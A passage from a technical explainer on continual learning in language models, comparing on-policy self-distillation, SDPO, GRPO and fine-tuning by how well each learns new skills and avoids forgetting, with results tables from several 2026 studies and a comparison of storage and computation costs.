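In all the methods so far, the teacher is the old model and its purpose is to preserve old behaviour. On-policy self-distillation uses a different teacher to convey the new skill. It relies on in-context learning, the ability of a language model to follow an example in its prompt without any change to its weights. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use it to learn from demonstrations, which are questions paired with good answers:

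1. The student answers a question without seeing the demonstration.
2. The teacher, which is nearly the same model, gets the question and the demonstration in its prompt. It reads the student's answer and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position.
3. The trainer updates the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.
4. The teacher's weights move a small step towards the student's, so that they follow a running average of the student's weights.

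Suppose the new skill is to request weather data from a service that accepts only postcodes, and the student writes a request with the name of a city. The teacher is given a demonstration of a correct request. It assigns similar probabilities to most of the student's tokens, but a much higher probability to a postcode where the city's name appears, so training mainly corrects that part of the request. Ordinary fine-tuning would instead train the student to reproduce the whole demonstration, including wording that has nothing to do with postcodes.

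The idea depends on a teacher that can solve the task while still writing much like the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues checked both conditions with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions about using software tools. The model solved 42% unaided and all of them with a demonstration in its prompt. With the demonstration, its KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations.

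When a model learned chemistry questions, tool use and medical questions in turn, it kept each skill while learning the next if trained with self-distillation, but lost earlier skills with ordinary fine-tuning. In single-task training, self-distillation was the only method that improved the new skill without a significant drop on six general tests. One alternative, fine-tuning normally and then distilling from the original model on general prompts, recovered only part of what the model had lost.

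Self-distillation also helps when demonstrations contain only short answers. Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before answering, scored 31.2% on the medical questions. Fine-tuning on short answers made its reasoning shorter and cut its score to 23.5%, while self-distillation raised it to 43.7%.

The results for learning new facts look just as good, but the comparison is uneven. The model learned about natural disasters in 2025, and the table shows the percentage of questions it then answered correctly. The indirect questions used the new facts without naming the events.

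| Training | Direct questions | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token training on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |

Shenfeld and colleagues gave the self-distillation teacher both the article and the answer, while fine-tuning used only the questions and answers. When they gave the teacher only the article, accuracy on direct questions was 75%. When they gave it only the answer, so that both methods used the same information, accuracy was lower still, and self-distillation did worse than fine-tuning.

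Small models make poor teachers because they learn less from an example in the prompt. On the chemistry questions, self-distillation did worse than fine-tuning for a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points better for a 7-billion-parameter model and seven points better for a 14-billion-parameter one. It also worked poorly for turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons first. Students sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text", although their prompts contained no text to refer to. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss stopped this.

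This loss includes no old material, unlike a KL penalty on replayed text. The student keeps its old abilities only if the changes in how it answers new questions are small and do not spread beyond them. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the protection against forgetting to training on the student's own answers, which it was already likely to write. Later studies have tested how far that protection extends.

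### Evidence against self-distillation as a defence

The most direct challenge concerns a related method, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. SDPO doesn't need demonstrations. The model attempts a problem several times, and the teacher's prompt then includes feedback, such as one of the successful attempts or an error message from a program. Given this feedback, the teacher computes new probabilities for each token in the original attempt.

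The usual alternative is reinforcement learning with GRPO, which gives each attempt a single score and raises or lowers the probability of all its tokens together. Qwen3-8B solved 48.8% of a set of programming problems after training with SDPO and 41.2% after GRPO. Its average on other tests fell from 43.5 to 42.4 with SDPO and to 41.8 with GRPO. Hübotter and colleagues conclude that SDPO offers a better balance between learning and forgetting, though the difference in forgetting is only 0.6 points and comes from training on one task.

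Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, trained a model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn, and found the opposite. SDPO learned faster at first. After the mathematics stage, it solved 56.4% of a set of competition problems, up from 32.7%, while GRPO reached 44.7%. By the end, SDPO's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and it scored 9.9% on tool use, compared with 48.9% for the original model. GRPO finished above the original model in every subject.

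These SDPO results came from a frozen teacher. When the teacher's weights moved 5% of the way towards the student's at each step, the model collapsed during the third subject and scored close to zero from then on. A teacher that changes quickly can copy the student's mistakes and reinforce them. On mathematics alone, Wang and colleagues copied the student's weights into the teacher every ten steps and froze the teacher in between. The model then scored 57.5% on the competition problems, compared with 34.4% when the teacher moved by 5% at each step.

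They also offer an explanation for why SDPO changes a model more than GRPO does. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time, solves it by method B 10% of the time and gets it wrong the other 60%. The table shows two ways to raise its success rate to 80%.

| | Method A | Method B | Wrong | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0 |
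| Smallest change | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.33 |
| Teacher that has read a solution by method B | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.77 |

A reward for correct answers doesn't favour either method, so the model can keep using both in their original proportions. A teacher that is given one solution tends to favour its method and style, which makes the student change more than the task requires. Wang and colleagues prove that, for the same success rate, this kind of teacher can never give a smaller divergence than the second row. The proof doesn't show that the additional change must harm old skills, but they also measured larger changes in the weights and responses with SDPO. Averaging the weights of the trained and original models recovered some of the lost abilities but reduced the gain in mathematics.

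This is evidence against SDPO over a long sequence of subjects. The method of Shenfeld and colleagues may do better. It gives the teacher an expert's demonstration for every question, and the student kept its skills over three tasks. Both methods train the student on its own answers, so that can't be enough to prevent forgetting.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *OPDArena* by varying the teacher. They trained Qwen models on 50,000 mathematics problems. In every distillation run, the student trained on its own answers and the teacher stayed frozen. The table gives the change in accuracy, in points, on mathematics and on seven general tests.

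| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | Qwen2.5-7B, general | Qwen3-8B, maths | Qwen3-8B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on written solutions | +9.8 | −4.5 | +16.0 | −2.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | +6.5 | +0.2 | +14.1 | +0.8 |
| Distillation from the fine-tuned model | +2.2 | −2.7 | +13.0 | −4.1 |
| Distillation from the reinforcement-learning model | +6.2 | −0.2 | +14.2 | +0.8 |
| Distillation from a larger model, Qwen3-14B | −0.8 | −1.3 | +0.2 | −1.1 |
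| Self-distillation with a written solution in the prompt | −0.6 | −0.5 | −3.0 | −0.1 |

Students distilled from the fine-tuned teacher also forgot earlier abilities, while those distilled from the teacher trained by reinforcement learning retained them. Self-distillation caused almost no forgetting, but the model also learned nothing new, so this result is weak evidence that the method protects against forgetting. The lack of learning contrasts sharply with the gains that Shenfeld and colleagues report. Xu and colleagues started from base models not yet trained to follow instructions, which may be worse at using a solution in the prompt, and their teacher never improved.

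In *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026) investigated why such studies disagree. In 1,200 training runs across two models and five tasks, they varied the source of the answers, how fast the teacher follows the student, and the direction of the KL divergence in the loss. The teacher's speed mattered most for learning. A faster teacher helped up to a point that depended on the task, and then did harm. A moving teacher could therefore have done better or worse than a frozen one in earlier studies, depending on the speed used.

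Whether the student or the teacher wrote the answers mattered mainly when a new task, such as arithmetic in base nine, contradicted an old habit. The student rarely produces useful attempts at such a task, so it learned much more from the teacher's answers. The choice of writer made almost no difference to how well the student kept its general abilities, which is further evidence that training on its own answers does not explain most of the retention. Models trained with ordinary fine-tuning still learned the most on the majority of tasks, but those trained with most versions of self-distillation forgot less for the amount they learned.

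### Storing text or generating it

The methods differ in what a developer has to keep between updates and in how much text the model has to generate. Stored text takes up little space and is quick to use, because a model can process all the tokens of a passage at once. Generating text takes longer, because the model must produce each token before starting the next.

| Method | Kept between updates | Written during an update |
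|---|---|---|
| Replay of stored text | Old text | Nothing |
| KL penalty on substitute text | Nothing beyond the model, if the text is public | Nothing |
| Self-generated replay | Nothing beyond the model | Passages of old-style text |
| Stored prompts with generated answers | Old prompts | Answers to those prompts |
| On-policy self-distillation | Nothing beyond the model | A new answer for every training example |

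The old model is frozen during an update, so it can generate its replay text once, in advance, and the trainer can reuse it. On-policy self-distillation needs fresh answers throughout training because the student keeps changing. Shenfeld and colleagues report that it took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and four times as long. SDPO adds little computation to reinforcement learning, which has to generate answers anyway.

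Deleting private documents doesn't remove them from the old model's weights, so parts of them could reappear in the replay text that it writes.
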